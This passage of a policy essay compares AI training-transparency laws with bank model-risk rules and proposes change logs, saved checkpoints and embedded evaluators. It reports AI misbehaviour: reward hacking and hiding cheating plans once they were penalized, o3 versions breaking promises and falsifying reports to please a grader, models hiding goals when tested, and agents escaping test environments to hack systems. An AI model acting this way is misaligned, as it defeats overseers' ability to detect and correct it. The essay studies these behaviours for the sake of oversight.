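Hashim and colleagues don't mention any duty in the three bills to preserve training data, rewards or a log of changes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, doesn't mention one either. It lists safety frameworks, incident reports and "increased transparency". The bills are mainly about whether a finished model is safe, and an evaluator who found GPT-4o's flattery would still have to ask OpenAI what caused it.

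For much of 2026 it seemed that Congress might override the state laws. A draft released in June would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI, as quoted in *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). That wording could easily cover a duty to describe training data, and a document from Trahan's office mentioned AB 2013 in this context.

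None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone can't cancel a state law. California's two laws therefore remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

Here are the current duties by the four tests used for the financial rules.

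| Duty | What the developer records | What triggers an update | Who checks | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Training methods, reasons, data, compute, energy | Relevant changes and new versions | AI Office or national authorities, on request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU public summary | Types and main sources of data | More training data | Any reader; the AI Office enforces | Same |
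| EU Model Report | Safety justification and tests; training in outline | Material changes; every six months for the most capable models | AI Office, without asking | The developer must show by other means that it follows the law, or face the same fine |
| SB 53 | Basic facts and risk assessments | New or substantially modified models; yearly review of the framework | Any reader; California's attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
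| AB 2013 | Descriptions of datasets | New releases and substantial modifications, including retraining | Any reader | No specific penalty |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework, release reports and incidents | Much as in SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Corrections while training is under way

The duties are weakest on what happens in the middle of training. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker described a model that, while being trained to write code by reinforcement learning, learned to get full reward by making a program quit before the tests ran. The obvious correction is to fix the tests, which might take an engineer an afternoon, and continue training.

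The researchers tested another correction. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat. When the researchers penalized the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing them out. A developer that had used this penalty even briefly would need to record it, because anyone who later relied on the model's written reasoning to detect cheating could be misled.

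| Duty | Rewards | Corrections during training | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Yes, in outline | Only if the developer thinks them important | Yes |
| EU public summary | No | No | Only additional data |
| EU Model Report | In outline; more if they serve as a safety measure | Only if they affect the assessment of risk | Yes, if material |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | Yes, but without training details |
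| AB 2013 | The data behind them at most | Changes to the data at most | Yes, for data |

The Model Report comes closest to covering the penalty. Under the code, developers should tell the AI Office if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, and describe the limitations of their safety measures. A conscientious developer would conclude that the penalty belongs in the report, but a developer that had forgotten the penalty could omit it in good faith. The code doesn't require developers to keep a log of corrections to consult when writing the report.

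The EU duties also begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used before then for research, development or prototyping. A developer could therefore train a model, find that it behaves dangerously and abandon it without preparing a technical file. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to summarize for California the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

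### What developers disclose now

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company discloses well enough. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Most of the large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

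The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true. The 2025 scores came before California's laws took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging these laws.

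Developers can disclose far more when they want to. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers reported that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The logbook records corrections made during training, and the engineers wrote it mainly for their own use. But Meta was giving the model to researchers, so it had less to lose by disclosing this than a company that sells access to its best model.

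### Trade secrets, security and copyright

Developers' most common objection is that training details are trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give competitors valuable information about its datasets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that the law required it to reveal trade secrets. A company can apparently comply by describing its data in fairly general terms, which makes the law easier to defend in court but makes the disclosures less useful to readers.

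The objection is weaker when the file is confidential. Officials who receive documents under Article 53 must protect trade secrets, as bank supervisors do. Developers still have reason to worry about leaks, as trading firms did when the CFTC wanted access to their source code. A description of a new training method may fit on one page, and a rival could use it without the model. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the AI industry also objected to the audits and data-sharing requirements in the June draft of the bill in Congress.

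OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size, training compute or training method. Disclosing data sources can also create a risk, because an attacker who knew which small websites a developer used could plant harmful examples there. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for about $60 they could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets. This risk is a good reason to leave small sites out of a public list, but a much weaker reason to avoid telling a regulator that a model was trained with a reward based on users' ratings.

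The copyright objection is different because disclosure can cost developers money when it works as intended. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over about 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that names such a library in its public summary gives authors evidence for a lawsuit. This serves the Commission's aim of letting rights holders use the summaries to enforce their rights.

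But the prospect of lawsuits can also discourage companies from keeping records, just as it can discourage lenders from testing for unequal outcomes. Before the authors sued, OpenAI had deleted two datasets of books that it had used to train earlier models, and the two sides later fought in court over why it had deleted them. The EU's rules and AB 2013 would now require a developer to describe such datasets, but the developer could still delete them, and then nobody could check the description against the data.

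## Which financial practices would suit frontier AI

No current law on training transparency requires a frontier developer to keep a list of the changes it made during training. A trading firm's change log, which has four entries, is probably the easiest record for a developer to copy from finance.

### A reward changed partway through training

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write software. The reward for each task is the share of hidden tests that the model's program passes. The model can also send questions to a simulated user. A third of the way through training, engineers notice that it sends too many, so they start subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each question.

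The penalty is small, but it can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the instructions for a task are unclear, and the model's program passes 70% of the tests on average if the model guesses and 73% if it asks one question. The old reward was equal to the share of tests passed, so it favored asking. The new one subtracts 0.05 for the question, which lowers the reward for asking from 0.73 to 0.68, below the 0.70 for guessing, so training will teach the model to guess.

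The penalty also applies when the model asks permission to delete the user's files. The tests don't check for permission, so asking now brings a 0.05 penalty and no benefit. The developer has unintentionally begun to train the model to delete files without asking.

A trading firm's log would contain this much about the change:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| When | September 14, 2026, at 3:20 p.m., after step 5,000 of 15,000 |
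| Who made it | An engineer on the coding team, by name |
| Who approved it | The head of reinforcement learning, by name |
| What it was | Penalty of 0.05 for each question to the user, in all coding tasks |

If the finished model deletes a customer's files, an investigator could use this entry to find the penalty and the people to ask about it. But the entry leaves out the reason for the change, the tasks it affected and its effect on the model's behavior. The developer could add eight fields to record this information.

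| Added field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The model asks 4.2 questions per task, and testers find most of them unnecessary |
| Tasks affected | 60,000 coding tasks, including 900 in which the model can delete files |
| Code and settings | Exact versions of the reward program before and after |
| What the reward program can read | The finished code and the questions, but not the model's written reasoning |
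| Rejected alternative | A penalty only for questions that the instructions already answer (harder to build) |
| Effect on behavior after 500 more steps | Questions per task down from 4.2 to 0.9; model asks before deleting files in 58% of cases, down from 97% |
| Saved versions | Steps 5,000 and 5,500 |
| Decision after review | No penalty for requests for permission; training restarted from step 5,000 |

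The figure for deleted files would reveal the problem early, but only if somebody thought to test for it. The field for affected tasks makes such a test more likely, because whoever fills it in has to notice that 900 of the tasks involve deletion.

The main argument against such a log is that engineers may make dozens of changes a week, and long forms for all of them would produce careless entries. Software could record the time, code, settings and tasks for every change. People would then need to write reasons only for changes to rewards, to safety training or to what the reward program can read.

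Naming the people responsible also gets harder as AI agents take over more of the work. If one agent wrote the penalty and another reviewed it, the log should record both agents' versions and name the employee responsible for the change, so that an investigator has a person to question.

### What intermediate versions can show

Even with both saved versions, the developer can't be sure that the penalty caused the change in behavior, because another 500 steps of training might have had the same effect without it. To find out, the developer could go back to step 5,000 and train for 500 steps with the old reward. This would take about 3% of the whole run's computation, which is too much to do for every change. But a developer that keeps the version from step 5,000, along with the tasks and settings, can run the comparison later if a problem appears.

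Storage is cheap by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a hundred versions would cost $28,000 a month. Security is a better objection to saving them, because each version is another target for theft, and one from before safety training might be more useful to a criminal than the finished product.

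*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that intermediate versions of a model are worth keeping. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They wanted to know whether the model did what its users and developers wanted, or what it believed would earn reward from its grader, the program that scores its answers. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developers want.

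The researchers therefore gave copies of the model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For another copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

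| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more than the early version's on what it believed about the grader. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version. A developer that tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

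The same pattern appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law, while its choices when those three conflicted with one another changed much less. So the later versions probably weren't just better at absorbing any document. But the increase was weaker on some coding tests, and the researchers don't know why.

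These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product that customers used. The researchers also can't identify from the comparison which reward or task made the model more sensitive to its grader. To do so, they would have needed a change log and versions saved just before and after the important changes.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the training run as well as the finished model. They could test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and rewards, and review a record of what the developer noticed during training and did about it. Apollo is particularly worried about a model that covertly pursues its own goals. Such a model might reveal those goals halfway through training but hide them by the end.

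The third kind of review would reveal a problem that no single log entry can show. Engineers who see alarming written reasoning might respond by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty rounds the model may have learned to write reasoning that alarms no one, whatever it goes on to do. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether hidden goals are easier to detect during training. It also wants to carry out such reviews itself, so it stands to benefit if they are adopted.

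### Training errors that developers found later

According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever deployed them, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a dataset meant to train the model against this. A change log might not have recorded the error, since nobody had decided to change anything. Comparing the planned datasets with those used would have revealed it, just as a list of installed versions would have revealed the outdated software on Knight Capital's eighth server.

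In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error that was harder to detect from the model's behavior. While training Claude Mythos Preview, it had mistakenly let the reward program read the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on the market. Rewarding a model based on its reasoning can make that reasoning misleading, as OpenAI's experiment with written plans to cheat showed. An automatic check of what the reward program could read would probably have caught the error before the first of the three models was finished.

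Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both errors, but it could do so only because it had found them. Outsiders can't tell how many similar errors other developers have missed or chosen not to disclose.

### Small updates to a model with many uses

Banks and trading firms can detect slow drift by comparing each new version of a model with the last one they validated. A frontier developer could do the same between major releases. For example, it could hold back any update to a chatbot that raises the share of test conversations in which it wrongly agrees with users by more than three percentage points over the last fully tested version.

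The test is harder to design for frontier AI than for finance, where one number, such as order size, captures much of the danger. A general-purpose model has thousands of behaviors that could change. If a developer tests 1,000 of them, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, even an unchanged model will set off about 50 alarms, and engineers would soon ignore them.

The developer would do better to choose perhaps 20 behaviors in advance, such as asking before deleting files, and to set stricter limits. If each test has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% (1 − 0.995^20). The developer should add to the list after every incident. But a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested could pass all 20 tests while its behavior outside them gets worse, so a cumulative test is better at catching accidental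 drift than deception.

### Validation without known outcomes

Under the 2011 American guidance, validators should have the right incentives, competence and influence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has shown that outsiders can raise serious objections. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's staff saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

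METR disagreed with Anthropic again about a later report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. A bank supervisor would see such disagreements as a good sign. But METR can't make Anthropic act on them, so it has less influence than the guidance called for a validator to have.

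Only some outside testers are validators in this sense. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessors who test safety claims with their own methods from those who add to the developer's capacity. The second kind may also find faults, but they are more like contractors on a bank's development team. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models, and it describes some of their work as open-ended testing with their own methods.

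The main difficulty is that a bank's validators eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, while nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, also considers companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside groups produce new evidence than certify those claims.

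This is a good reason not to let a validator declare a model safe, but a much weaker reason to go without validators, because many facts about training are easy to check. An outsider with access who understands reinforcement learning could confirm that the developer used every planned safety dataset and that the reward program couldn't read the model's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

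### An inventory of unreleased and retired models

British bank supervisors want model inventories to include retired models and models under development. This matters more for a frontier developer than for a bank. An undeployed loan model does no harm, but an unreleased language model may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed month, without waiting for a model release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. An inventory of each company's models would help with such an assessment because evaluators could check that they had been given the most capable one.

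Retired models belong on the list because developers train new models on old models' answers. If a developer discovers that a retired model had learned to flatter users, the developer needs to know which later models were trained on that model's answers.

One training run can produce thousands of saved versions, so a developer could list a version only once somebody uses it outside its own training and testing, for example by giving it access to the company's code. Competitors could still learn from the list how far ahead the developer was, which is a reason to show it to a regulator or evaluator without publishing it.

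### Approval before major changes

Approval is the only one of these practices that can stop a dangerous change without relying on the developer's judgment. It is also the slowest, and European banks complained of waiting several years for decisions on their capital models. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in that time.

The rules for bank models use thresholds, such as a 15% fall in risk-weighted assets, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for training. In the example with the questions, a penalty of 0.05 was enough to make the model stop asking permission, while a much larger change to the reward for tidy code might not affect safety. A regulator that had to approve every change to a reward would waste most of its effort.

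Approval makes more sense for new powers than for new training settings. A developer could need permission before it first lets a model work unsupervised on the company's own systems, or before it deliberately trains a model on the model's written reasoning. These decisions are rarer and easier to recognize than changes to rewards.

A regulator could avoid long delays by copying the European Central Bank, which lets banks use a changed capital model early but holds back most of the benefit until it has inspected the model. An AI developer could likewise start using a new model at once, but the model would have no internet access and no ability to change training code until reviewers had finished. The developer would then have a good reason to hand over complete records quickly. An AI regulator would also have far fewer firms to deal with than the central bank does.

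### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent access, and pointed to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can instead examine this material and publish their conclusions.

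The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

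In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Under federal law, an OCC examiner may examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime.

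| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | OCC examiners at a national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | The company's consent | Agreements with the company | Federal law |
| Extent of access | Similar to that of the company's own risk staff | An agreed scope | All the bank's affairs |
| What the public sees | METR's reports, with any redactions | The assessors' reports, with any redactions | Formal enforcement orders, but not examination reports |
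| Means of getting a problem fixed | Persuasion and publicity | Persuasion and publicity | Formal criticism, binding orders and fines |

Evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can, but they can't order corrections. The EU's AI Office has legal powers closer to a bank supervisor's, although it has no permanent staff inside the companies.

The first large test of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, as well as test scores of internal models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

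Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could speed up other developers. The right to redact was much wider than the categories announced in October. This may be because METR had started the work in August, but neither the announcement nor the report makes clear which terms will apply to the next large assessment.

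The formal terms of a review may also be a poor guide to what a company removes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. That review relied only on an internal report, so it probably contained less information that a competitor would want.

METR did have the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For a review earlier in the year, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of another Anthropic risk report and judged whether the company had good reasons for each redaction. Bank supervisors could learn from this practice, since readers of a bank's public statements get no such guide to what is missing.

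Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because METR has only about 35 employees and Anthropic can end its access at any time, while a bank can't opt out of supervision. The figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) support the point about staff. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

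Gyges is right that voluntary access isn't supervision, and calling it supervision could make a law seem less necessary. But METR produced evidence about a company's internal work that no regulator had published, and it publicly disagreed with the company. Until governments have their own inspectors, the realistic alternative to these evaluators is relying on what developers say about their own work.

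A dispute in Britain shows how little an outsider can do without legal powers. After METR's report appeared, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), which argued that a company can show Parliament material in confidence without publishing it, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A bank would have had to give its supervisor the document when first asked.

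### Confidential inspection or public evidence

Finance has relied heavily on confidential inspection, so the public has little evidence of whether the bank guidance worked. Cotra gives three reasons to publish as much evidence as possible about AI risk. Companies learn safety methods from each other mainly through publications, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Publication lets outside scientists contribute, and they have less to gain from rapid development. It also lets people judge whether an evaluator was careless or overly friendly, which a confident conclusion could otherwise conceal.

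Trade secrets are the main reason for confidentiality, but Apollo points out that some leak more easily than others. Some information, such as the 60,000 coding tasks, is valuable only in bulk, so an inspector could read samples on the developer's own computers without being able to take the whole set. But an inspector who has understood a new training method can't forget it. For secrets like this, Apollo suggests confidentiality agreements like those used for financial auditors, who routinely see information that could move share prices.

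Much of what matters for safety is in neither group. The developer in the example could publish that a penalty on questions cut requests for permission from 97% to 58%, without releasing the tasks or the code. Other developers could then check their own rewards for the same mistake. Confidential inspection would confirm the figures and cover the material that has to stay secret. It works best in addition to publication and would be a poor substitute for it.

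### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Financial rules are written for models with a known purpose. The loan-default model estimates one thing for one kind of customer, so its validators know what to test. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. A change log still works for such a model, because it records what engineers did to it, however people later use it. Validation and thresholds are much harder to apply, because both depend on knowing which results count as bad.

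A record of past results is also less reassuring for rare disasters than for loan defaults. If each new frontier model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 55% chance that 30 models in a row would cause none (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). A clean history therefore doesn't show that a training process is safe. For the same reason, regulators may never be able to show statistically that better training records prevent catastrophes.

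Banks bear many of their own losses. JPMorgan and Knight lost their own money, which gave their managers a strong reason to fix what went wrong. A frontier developer's mistakes may mainly harm people who never used its product. A log that only the developer can read does little to protect them, so the case for outside inspection is stronger than it is for an ordinary trading algorithm.

Frontier AI can also cause harm before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. Bank supervisors can usually wait until a bank wants to use a model. But for frontier AI, the record has to exist during training and testing, and somebody outside the team has to be able to read it then.

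Because there are few frontier developers, inspectors could get to know each company well, but they would find it harder to publish results anonymously. The European Central Bank could publish its inspectors' findings without identifying any bank. If inspectors reported that two of five AI companies had kept poor records, readers would quickly start guessing which two.

If only a handful of companies can give evaluators access, an evaluator that offends one could lose much of its work, even if, like METR, it takes no payment. The OCC gets most of its budget from fees that banks must pay whatever its examiners find. A law could fund evaluators of frontier AI through similar fees and let a public authority assign them to companies.
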